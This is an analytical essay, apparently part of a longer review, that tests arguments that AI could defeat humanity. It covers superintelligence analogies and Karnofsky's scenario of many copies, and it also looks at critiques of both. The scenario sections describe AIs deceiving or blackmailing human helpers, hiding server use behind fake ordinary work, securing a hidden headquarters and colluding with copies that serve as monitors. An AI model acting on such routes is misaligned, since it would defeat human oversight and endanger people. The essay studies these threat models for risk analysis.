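Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The AI they describe starts without a body and acts through people, whom it pays or blackmails. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they support this with the example of @Truth_Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X that posted requests for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. They imagine the AI then breaking into the systems that run critical infrastructure and eventually controlling robots and heavy machinery.

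The cryptocurrency example is good evidence that a program can attract money from willing donors. It is weaker evidence of how a program would fare in a contest, because nobody tried to stop it from collecting the money or to take the money away afterwards.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that the advantage would come mainly from technology. As a minimum, it describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, getting through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to beat us for the same reason that a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one. A critical Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book quotes a similar comparison from them, in which a cavalry regiment from 1825 faces modern firepower.

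A modern army would almost certainly beat cavalry, but such comparisons start after one side already has better weapons, and the modern army did not get its weapons by thinking alone. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow the scientists down, just as a car that is a hundred times faster does not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. It expects them to need fewer tests, because they could rely on careful planning and cheap simulations as designers of space probes do. Critics doubt that simulation could replace experiments on unfamiliar machinery (for example, *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*).

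The size of the technological gap also depends on how quickly it opens. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that MIRI's essay *The Problem* effectively relies on a very fast takeoff, meaning a very short interval between AI at roughly human level and AI far beyond it. The commenter raised the possibility that people could have three years to work with near-human systems. In that case, humanity would have three years' warning and some advanced AI of its own.

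### Predicting the winner without the moves

Sceptics often ask exactly how the agent would win. In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish hard calls from easy calls. It is hard to say what strategy or technology a superintelligence would use, but they consider it easy to say that it would win. Similarly, we can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human player, although we cannot say which moves it will make.

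*AI can win a conflict against us*, a page from the educational project AISafety.info, explains why we should expect to be unable to predict how a more intelligent AI would defeat us. If you could reliably predict the moves that the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen would use to beat you, you would be as good as he is. A person's failure to describe a convincing takeover is therefore weak evidence that no takeover would work. This is a sound reply to sceptics who ask how an AI would win, and it does not depend on any claim about chimpanzees or conquistadors.

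The comparison with Stockfish does not establish that a superintelligent agent would defeat humanity. Our confidence in Stockfish comes from a long record of games, which even someone who does not know the rules of chess can look up. There is no such record for contests between superintelligent agents and humanity, so we would have to infer the winner from the general claim that greater intelligence wins contests of this kind, which is the claim in dispute.

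Defenders of the argument think the real world makes the agent's victory more certain. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, has described the world as a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI adds that we could anticipate a hundred new methods of attack and still have covered only a small fraction of those possible. AISafety.info says the abstract argument matters only if the space of strategies is large and complex enough to contain surprisingly effective ones.

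A large space of possible strategies helps a more intelligent agent only if it contains good strategies that people have overlooked and some pattern that leads a careful thinker to them. An agent guessing a random 256-bit encryption key, for example, has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys to try, and one of them is certain to work. But if the cipher is sound, wrong guesses contain no clues about the right key, so greater intelligence does not improve the agent's chance with each guess.

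People had played the board game Go for thousands of years when AlphaGo Zero, which learned it from scratch without access to human matches, became stronger than any human player in three days. Generations of experts had evidently missed a great deal about the game. This is probably the best evidence that thinking can uncover winning strategies in a domain that people believe they understand well.

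However, AlphaGo Zero could practise with the complete rules of its game, and no agent has complete rules for the real world. *Chess bots do not have goals* makes a similar objection to the comparison with Stockfish, arguing that no training environment can be as complex as the real world. Defenders of the comparison answer that the training environment may not need to be that complex. For example, an AI might learn to write software in simulated environments and then help to build AI that can do science.

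Some real-world strategies have succeeded even though almost nobody saw them coming. AISafety.info's example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions anonymously without doing anything that required being human. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* mentions a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which an AI releases a virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that humanity will turn to it for the cures. The reviewer had always found this part of the case plausible, having seen how much better parents are than their children at planning and how much more experience they have. But parents also own the house and control the money, so their advantage is poor evidence of what planning contributes by itself.

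### People and chimpanzees

The most common analogy compares us with chimpanzees. AISafety.info argues that if all the world's chimpanzees banded together against us, we would defeat them, even though they are physically stronger and even if there were as many of them as of us. By this analogy, superintelligent AI would have a similar advantage over us.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of *Superintelligence* that Grace quotes, doubts that power follows intelligence so closely. He argues that brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans than in the last step to humans, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants have far larger and more complex brains than mice but do not control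 the lives of mice.

Another objection is that human power comes mainly from accumulated culture. One member of Grace's reading group argued that the capabilities of a person 20,000 years ago were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with technology and the internet. Human intelligence has changed little since then, so it cannot explain most of the increase in capabilities. The stock of knowledge has grown, through language, writing and the division of work among specialists. Other members pointed to theories that the crucial human ability is using symbols, or sharing intentions and so working together.

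The analogy depends on human culture. If a thousand chimpanzees fought a thousand human adults who had grown up without language, tools or anyone to teach them, it is not obvious that the humans would win, even though they would have the same brains as people who build rifles.

Bostrom's defenders have two replies. The first is that people had spread across the planet in the Stone Age and chimpanzees had not, so humans must have had some dramatic advantage well before agriculture and writing. This is fair, but the early migrants relied on fire, clothing and stone tools, all of which they learned from one another.

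The second is that an AI could have the cultural advantages too. The guide acknowledges that AI may well have more bandwidth and be better than people at storing and retrieving relevant facts. It could also start with everything people have written down. If culture gave us power over chimpanzees, an agent that absorbs and shares knowledge much better than we do might gain power over us.

The problem with this reply is that people would have the same library. Unlike chimpanzees, we can read our books and use our weapons, and we can also use other AI systems. Another member of the group suspected that improvements in passing on culture are reaching diminishing returns. Bostrom himself notes that we get to make the first move, an advantage gorillas never had. The analogy shows that one species can come to dominate another without being stronger, but our own rise took many thousands of years,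 and chimpanzees were never able to switch us off.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Looking for a closer precedent in human history, Daniel Kokotajlo describes in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) how small European forces conquered large regions within a few years. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire, and Francisco Pizarro the Inca Empire, with far less power than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo explained in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that he was challenging a simple model of military conflict, having heard researchers claim that an entity needs more power than everyone else combined before it can take over.

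Local allies did much of the fighting. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. Smallpox also weakened the defenders. The familiar story of a few brilliant adventurers comes partly from Spanish accounts. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that these accounts infantilised the native population and presented the conquest as a just war.

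Kokotajlo answers the point about disease with a third case. Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean, usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and disease played no part in his success. He planned to seize strategic ports and control the region's trade, and according to Kokotajlo he had done so by 1513. But holding ports is much less than ruling India or China, and Albuquerque, without the help of an epidemic, won much less than the small forces in the other two cases.

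His answer about the allies is more persuasive. Cortés recruited those armies locally, and after defeating the Aztecs he sent them against neighbouring peoples. An agent could similarly win by persuading some people to fight others, in which case humanity would not be acting as one player. The outcome would also depend on the grievances the agent found, just as Cortés depended on the enemies the Aztecs had already made.

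The role of technology is harder to assess. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, written before he read further into the history, Kokotajlo guessed that steel armour had mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but he gave this ranking only a 20% chance of being right. He has also argued that the conquistadors' technology was not that much better overall than their opponents'. Critics reply that steel and horses gave the Spaniards an enormous advantage over opponents who had neither. Kokotajlo responds that the advantage looks enormous because we know the result, and that someone comparing the two sides on paper beforehand would have underestimated it.

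He also expected to find that the Aztecs had made mistakes such as never considering that Cortés might kidnap their emperor. If so, the kidnapping is a good example of a winning move that the losing side had not imagined.

The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, so their conquests don't show what superior intelligence adds. The conquests are evidence that a small force with better equipment, useful information and ruthless tactics can sometimes beat a large one, which is worrying because an agent might not need superintelligence to do the same. Kokotajlo himself says that the cases prove nothing about AI. He also chose three successes, and we would need to count the failed expeditions to learn how often such gambles succeed.

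### The step that carries the weight

Without the analogies, the argument needs three things to be true. A plan must exist that would defeat people from the agent's starting position (*E*). The agent must find the plan and recognise that it would work (*F*). It must then carry the plan out (*C*). The chance of winning is

$$P(\text{win}) = P(E)\times P(F \mid E)\times P(C \mid E, F)$$

If each factor is 80%, the agent wins about 51% of the time. Greater intelligence clearly raises the second factor and probably the third. It raises the first much less, since that depends on the agent's resources, the defences around it and what physics allows. A highly intelligent agent may be able to improve its position, but only if there is a way to do so.

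The argument therefore rests mostly on the claims that undiscovered winning strategies exist and that an agent can find them by thinking. The history of technology supports the first claim. No one in the 11th century could have listed the weapons of the 21st, and we probably still haven't found everything worth finding. The second claim has much less support, because people developed those weapons through generations of experiment and industry. Go is the clearest case of discovery by computation alone, but the computer was given the rules of the game.

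MIRI offers a way to make do with less certainty about any particular plan. A superintelligence could prepare and attempt many takeovers at once, and only one would have to work. With *n* independent plans that each have a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

so ten plans with a 10% chance each would give the agent a 65% chance overall. But the plans are unlikely to be independent. If all ten fail whenever people notice the agent and cut its power, they may together be little better than one. Attempting ten plans also gives people ten chances to notice.

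In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale examines possible routes to world domination one at a time, asking how plausible each is and whether it relies on familiar technology such as drones or on a breakthrough such as nanotechnology. Finding one plausible route would greatly strengthen the case that a winning plan exists. Ruling out every route examined would weaken the case but not refute it, because its defenders expect the agent to use a route that nobody has listed.

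## The view that numbers and speed would be enough

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly the abilities of capable people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Unlike Bostrom's argument, his doesn't depend on undiscovered strategies. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, which is more than a reward-seeking agent would need to do to win.

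He supposes that people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers how the attempt would go. He sets aside whether the systems would want to do this.

### From one system to a population

Karnofsky starts from the difference between the cost of training an AI system and the cost of running it. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, but it happens once, and running the finished system is cheap by comparison. Whoever has the computing power to train a system can therefore use the same machines afterwards to run a great many copies. If training took *C* operations and one copy uses *c* operations a second, the number of copies that could run for a year is

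$$N = \frac{C}{c \times 3.15\times 10^{7}}$$

where the last number is the seconds in a year.

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need. He imagined a system that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would use 10¹⁴ a second, so the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could also run for nearly 8,800 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

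Karnofsky suggests that each AI copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, so the copies could earn money and rent hardware to run more copies. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same machines. He thinks there could quickly be billions of them.

The earnings should be discounted, since traders earn a lot partly because few people can do the job, and 300 million new traders would be competing for much the same profits. There is also little evidence so far of agents getting rich. Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods for 69 employees. They closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting their owners on each decision. The agents could evidently bargain, but the company had given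 them the $100 budgets they spent.

### Helpers and a headquarters

Karnofsky concedes that if everyone realised what the copies were doing, people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers stand. The copies therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories in safety.

The AI copies could get a safe place to run by recruiting human helpers, whom they might deceive, blackmail, or promise to treat better once AI is in charge. A helper could rent servers and buy land in their own name, and the authorities would see only a human business. The copies could also exploit security holes in their owner's systems and use the server farm for themselves while faking ordinary work. If people had already put the copies in control of drones and other weapons, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

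Karnofsky expects the AIs' headquarters to grow until people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate today to attack many small countries. The AIs in his scenario would then overpower everyone. A reward-seeking agent could stop earlier if it could run its machines without human industry, because a lasting deterrent would be enough to keep people away from its reward.

He does not think that keeping the number of AIs small would solve the problem. Idle computing power would then be "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single AI could hack into a few servers, copy itself, recruit some helpers and rent more machines, and it might look like an ordinary finance company. Idle computing power is fairly scarce at the moment. A May 2026 newsletter, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, estimated that demand for AI output was growing much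 faster than the capacity to produce it, so an escaped copy would have to outbid paying customers or steal machines that were already in use.

### Counting the copies again

Karnofsky counted copies of a hypothetical system, but we can repeat his calculation with the computing used to train a real one. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4 (2025), took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's central estimate for running a human-level system is 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times what Karnofsky assumed. At that rate, that much computing would run about 16,000 copies for a year. At 10¹³ operations a second, it would run about 1.6 million.

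The lower figure is probably closer to the computing power today's language models use. As a rule of thumb, a model does two operations per active parameter (each adjustable number it uses at that step) for every word or piece of a word it writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters, writing 50 of these a second, would do 10¹³ operations a second.

A training run is only part of what a developer could use, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five leading developers in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, and the five together had about 6.1 million. Training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours by Epoch AI's estimate, or 28,000 chips for a year, so each chip averaged about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the fleets ran at the same rate, the counts would be:

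| Operations a second for one copy | Copies for a year from Grok 4's training budget | Copies on OpenAI's whole fleet | Copies on all five fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 16,000 | 1 million | 3.5 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 160,000 | 10 million | 35 million |
| 10¹³ | 1.6 million | 100 million | 350 million |

The fleet columns give high estimates. They assume that the developers stop everything else, although about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving users. Chips also usually do less useful arithmetic when they write text than when they train a model.

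Karnofsky's count of 300 million copies is about 20,000 times the lowest count, because he assumes a training run 2,000 times larger and copies that each need a tenth of the compute to run. He imagined a training run of 10³⁰ operations in 2036, but training runs may reach that size sooner. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in them grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030. But Epoch AI also warns that the leading developers may soon use a much larger share of the world's AI chips, after which growth would depend more on how fast the world can make new ones.

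For a given training budget, the number of copies depends almost entirely on the assumed cost of running each one. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 relies on vague public statements by xAI, but its error would have to be very large to matter as much as a hundredfold range in running costs. Across that range, Grok 4's budget would pay for anything from a workforce the size of a large company's to one nearly as large as the US armed forces.

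The formula also implies that the harder a human-level system is to train, the larger its first population will be. This is why Karnofsky says a later arrival would only increase his numbers. If developers reach human level soon and cheaply, the training budget will be enough to run fewer copies.

Real deployments are much smaller than the fleet totals. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. The closeness to 16,000 is a coincidence, because the figure includes agents that are waiting for a test to finish, which use hardly any computing power, and leaves out the agents that customers run. Anthropic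 also said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research it measured, so these agents were not yet the remote workers of Karnofsky's example.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking what goes on inside Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

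### Copies make the same mistakes

Copies of one system are less varied than a human workforce of the same size. Because they all have the same training, a thousand copies checking a plan may all overlook the same flaw, which people with different backgrounds might catch.

Some standard statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose that *n* copies each estimate something, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

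$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, 16,000 copies, or even a billion, are worth about ten independent judges. This would be a serious handicap in a contest the agent cannot rehearse. If one copy misjudges how people will respond to an attack, the others probably will too. People could also exploit the similarity, since a trick that fools one copy is likely to fool many.

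Copies of a model can evidently spread a solution as well as repeat an error. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a small example, in which researchers set ten copies of OpenAI's GPT‑6.1 Sol against ten copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in a team game. A software bug stopped the agents from breaking blocks. Several of the Claude copies concluded that breaking blocks was impossible, while the GPT copies worked out what was wrong and shared ways around it.

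Defenders of Karnofsky's argument can also answer that shared errors limit the copies' judgement much more than their labour. If 16,000 copies write 16,000 different programs, they still do a vast amount of work, even if every program has the same kind of bug. Some of the similarity comes from giving the copies the same information, and that is easy to change. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports that Clement Pang, who builds software for managing groups of agents, found that code reviewers that had not seen the earlier discussion regularly spotted an option the original agent had never considered.

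This reply only partly succeeds, because fresh reviewers lack the first agent's assumptions about the task but share any blind spot that comes from training. Adding agents with different training would help more, but they might not share the first agent's goal.

### People own the machines

Karnofsky compares the danger to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We should certainly worry about such people, but they would have their own power stations, whereas the AI copies would start on machines that people own and power.

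Those machines are also concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from other companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The largest known AI data centre has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. A few companies could remove most of the copies in the table at once if they agreed to cut the power.

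Karnofsky replies that the AIs could set up a headquarters, and he thinks a relatively modest amount of safe property could house a huge population of them, possibly underground or across several sites. Whether he is right again depends on how much computing power each copy needs. At 10¹³ operations a second per copy, a headquarters for a million copies would need about 18,000 H100s drawing 28 megawatts. Renting them at about $2 per chip-hour would cost around $310 million a year. A rich ally might be able to pay that, and the machines could sit in several rented buildings. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per copy, the headquarters would be too large to pass off as a trading firm, because it would need 1.8 million chips, more than OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025, and about two and a half times the power of the largest known data centre.

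The copies would not need to move at all if they could misuse their owner's machines unnoticed, and their numbers would help them do that. Every agent action on Anthropic's internal platform goes through an automated monitor before it takes effect. According to Mint, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. People who supervise thousands of agents have to rely on software to select what they review. If that software includes copies of the same agent, those copies might help the agents they are supposed to monitor. Karnofsky makes this point about a takeover in general, arguing that the AIs people turned to for help might be working with the attackers.

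### Acting together

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate and says little about how hard this would be, beyond noting that they could email one another. How much coordination they need depends on the work they are doing.

Some work can be split into pieces that hardly affect each other. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes a study in which each agent examined the effects of disrupting one gene in mouse brain cells. The agents finished in 32 minutes, and the researchers estimated that people reviewing the same material one gene at a time would need months to a year. A single agent with the largest workload cited 11 references, while the group cited more than 700. Experts who did not know which method had produced each report preferred the group's report 75% of the time. The study is good evidence for the speed that Karnofsky's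 argument relies on, at least when somebody has already split up the task.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that the experimental data are sparse and that the pattern could change. If he is right, a million copies would be much better at searching for security holes or deceiving a million people than at inventing a new weapon. Karnofsky's argument could still hold, because it requires the copies to match human civilisation in total output, not to have ideas that no person could have. But the shrinking gains would weaken his feedback loop, in which copies do the research that makes it possible to run more copies.

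When tasks depend on one another, agents also have to keep each other informed. Fifty agents can form 1,225 pairs, and 16,000 can form about 128 million. In another of the Minecraft tests, researchers gave 50 copies of GPT‑6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the colony gave up many of its ambitious plans and became bureaucratic. Four agents spent 11 minutes deciding which of them would apply one piece of fertiliser to a block of wheat.

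Poor organisation in a game is weak evidence about what more capable agents could do, and human organisations waste time too. The agents had no experienced manager, and developers are already building shared task lists and messaging for groups of agents. Tom's Hardware reported that GPT agents beat Claude agents 6–1 in a strategy game, which the researchers attributed to the GPT agents working more like a hive. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, agents also cooperated on something their developer had never authorised.

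Copies of a reward-seeking agent may also fail to cooperate because each may have its own reward channel, a problem that Karnofsky's assumption leaves out. Two copies could run the same program and yet each care only about the number that its own camera sees. People could then offer reward to any copy that informs on the others. Suppose that a joint takeover has an 80% chance of bringing each copy a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise brings nothing. A copy does better to report the plot if it believes that people will give it a reward of 0.9 forever for doing so.

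The copies may not believe such an offer, since people who discovered a plot would have an obvious motive to switch them all off. Each copy could also predict its fellow conspirators more easily than a human rebel could, by asking what it would do itself. The problem disappears if a developer gives thousands of copies one shared reward signal, since every copy then gains whenever any of them secures it.

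## The view that intelligence does not amount to power

Bostrom and Karnofsky disagree about how intelligent AI would have to be to defeat humanity, but both expect its abilities to give it control. Some critics think the argument fails at this step. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan divide intelligence into capability, or what a system can do, and power, or the ability to change one's environment. A program that can beat every living chess player, for example, is highly capable but has no power beyond the board. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded thinking about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025).

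Kapoor and Narayanan do not assume that more capable AI systems will be more powerful. People who worry about superintelligence tend to make that assumption, so they concentrate on how to keep control of such systems. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan think safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power *over* others, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from power *to* act, the capacity to do a broad range of things. An agent could grow rich and gain much more power to act while its operators could still switch it off. To win the contest, a reward-seeking agent has to end people's power over it. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he considers the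 case for expecting such powerful AI speculative.

### Where power comes from

Critics of the chimpanzee analogy attribute human power to accumulated culture, and Grace (2022) agrees in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. In her example, a Stone Age genius has trouble even fetching water, while an average American today can have drinks delivered from overseas.

Grace also argues that one more clever individual would add little. Someone twice as clever as anyone else doesn't get technology that is twice as good, and can only buy a larger share of the technology on sale to everyone. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the famously brilliant John von Neumann did not drastically shorten it. Grace thinks that expecting an AI somewhat smarter than a person to make better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about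 a hundred thousand.

She allows for exceptions where success depends on the single best mind. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve one of difficulty ten, an AI only slightly better than one of those mathematicians would surpass all of humanity by solving a ten.

Karnofsky's answer would be to run a hundred thousand copies of a human-level system. On most assumptions, OpenAI's chips could already run more than that if such a system existed. The copies would make up for the shortage of labour, but OpenAI would still own the chips and everything the copies produced. Grace points out that AI systems do not vote, hold property or receive wages, and that people may choose not to let them. If the proceeds of their work go to their owners, AI systems could be very productive without gaining any power, except by doing the work in a way that also furthers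 their own goals. An AI that writes advertisements, for example, might do this through its choice of wording.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. For example, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many inventors like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and does not expect one AI to outthink everyone.

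A reader replied that an AI could combine abilities that are usually divided among people. A brilliant physicist may understand nothing about politics, and a president may not know what physics could do for him. Thousands of copies of an AI that understood both might pursue a shared goal in ways that nobody could stop. This is a good reply to the claim that scientific intelligence and political skill are separate, and Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But the reader adds that such systems must also be "given the opportunity" to gain control, and people in a contest would try to deny them that opportunity.

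Grace knows of no reason to expect greater intelligence to overcome a large initial disadvantage in money, allies and trust. She mentions that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. This earnings gap is weak evidence about a contest with humanity, since most of these people are not trying to seize power. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she disagrees with people who think disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

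### How much room there is above us

An AI can vastly outperform people at a task only if people are far from the best possible performance. People are already close to it at noughts and crosses. Grace adds that forks may already be 95% as good as a fork can be, in which case even a brilliant designer could improve them very little. She guesses that there is a lot of room above human ability in the areas that matter, but doesn't think this is obvious.

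*The Power of Intelligence* imagines a superintelligence with unlimited cognitive ability, memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. No lesser mind could do anything that this one could not. The essay acknowledges that it would be suspicious if people already happened to be close to the limit of what such a mind could do.

Grace accepts that competitive tasks probably leave plenty of room for improvement, because a player can always gain from being slightly better than a rival. The forks therefore give little reassurance about a contest with an advanced agent. But the same reasoning applies to the agent's opponents. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with the courts reaching much the same verdicts as before.

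The agent's opponents would also have AI. An AI that made art in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 using the new image generators. Grace sees some advantages that an agent might still have over a person with AI tools. The person might not have an equivalent tool, and the agent can take account of its final goal at every stage of the work. The agent also wastes no time passing questions to a tool and reading the answers. That delay matters in a fight that lasts seconds, such as one between hackers, but hardly at all in a plan that takes months.

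The history of chess is a reason not to rely too much on human–machine teams. In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the human player no longer adds anything.

### Why long plans may gain little from intelligence

The chess history comes from Barak and Edelman (2022), who nonetheless believe that people with AI tools could compete. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* distinguishes short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, because others can judge the design on its merits. The head of a company or country needs a strategy that works over years, and nobody can assess it with confidence until someone has carried it out.

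Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at many short-term tasks, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build AI that can pursue long-term goals. They doubt that such AI would be much better at strategy than people helped by short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers. They argue that for AI to take control, the first firm would have to dominate the second.

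They don't expect this, because cognitive skill has diminishing returns as plans get longer. A chess program can examine the possible replies to a queen sacrifice several moves ahead, but a company that sells a product at a loss cannot list everything its rivals, customers and regulators might do over the next ten years. Errors grow the further ahead anyone looks, until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb.

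Barak and Edelman support this view with the results of Swedish army entrance tests. Male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, the chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85 and mayors about 0.6. Yet those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

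The figures show that societies don't choose their leaders mainly for cognitive ability. They are weaker evidence that more cognitive ability wouldn't help those leaders, because medical schools select people by examination and boards of directors do not. Among chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest. This fits the view that intelligence does contribute to power at least as well, since running a bigger company involves managing more people and making longer plans.

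They also argue that long-term strategy is hard to learn. Suppose an agent is rewarded only at the end of a 50-step task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. The agent will finish only about 0.5% of the time, so it will rarely get a reward to learn from. AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try again, but nobody can rerun a political campaign from an earlier point.

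This part of their case looks weaker than it did in 2022. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of its agents had built a working operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the claim because the "single prompt" behind it was thousands of lines long and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they also counted it as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Building an operating system is still a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, however long it takes, because people can test whether the system works.

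One reader objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that beats people, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. They don't need to show this if they claim only that such strategies are hard to find. Their conclusion is about what is likely, and it depends on how unpredictable the world is.

### Forecasting and steering a chaotic world

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially. If the first measurement has an error of δ₀ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time *t* is roughly δ₀ multiplied by *e* to the power of λ*t*. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at the prediction horizon

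$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.05 °C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 5 °C. The horizon is then about 13 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it to 33 days, and a million times more precise to 53. The real gains would be smaller because small disturbances, such as gusts, grow faster than large ones.

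Intelligence can correct a bad theory of the atmosphere, but once the theory is right, only better measurements extend the forecast. Grace doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is not a sceptic, accepts a similar limit in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that some systems are so chaotic that even an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could not predict them much better than today's people and computers.

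The formula is only an analogy when applied to human affairs. Barak and Edelman say they don't mean societies are chaotic in the full mathematical sense, and nobody has measured λ for an election or a war.

Defenders of Bostrom's view can answer that people face the same limits, and that the agent only has to forecast better than they do. In the example, an agent with the thousandfold better instruments would know about a storm up to 20 days before anyone else, which could decide a naval battle. But this lead would come from its instruments, and people could build the same ones. Beyond 33 days, both sides would be guessing, and the side with more ships would have the advantage. The agent might therefore have a lead over short periods, but the reply doesn't show that a secret plan could work if every move had to go right for ten years.

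The agent might not need to forecast so far ahead, because it could correct errors as they appear, as a cyclist stays upright by correcting each wobble. If the temperature in a greenhouse drifted from its target at the same rate as the errors in the forecast grow, an agent that brought it back to within 0.05 °C every day would keep it within about 0.07 °C of the target for as long as the heating worked. The agent could also choose plans that do not depend on details it cannot predict, as a casino makes money without knowing where the roulette ball will land.

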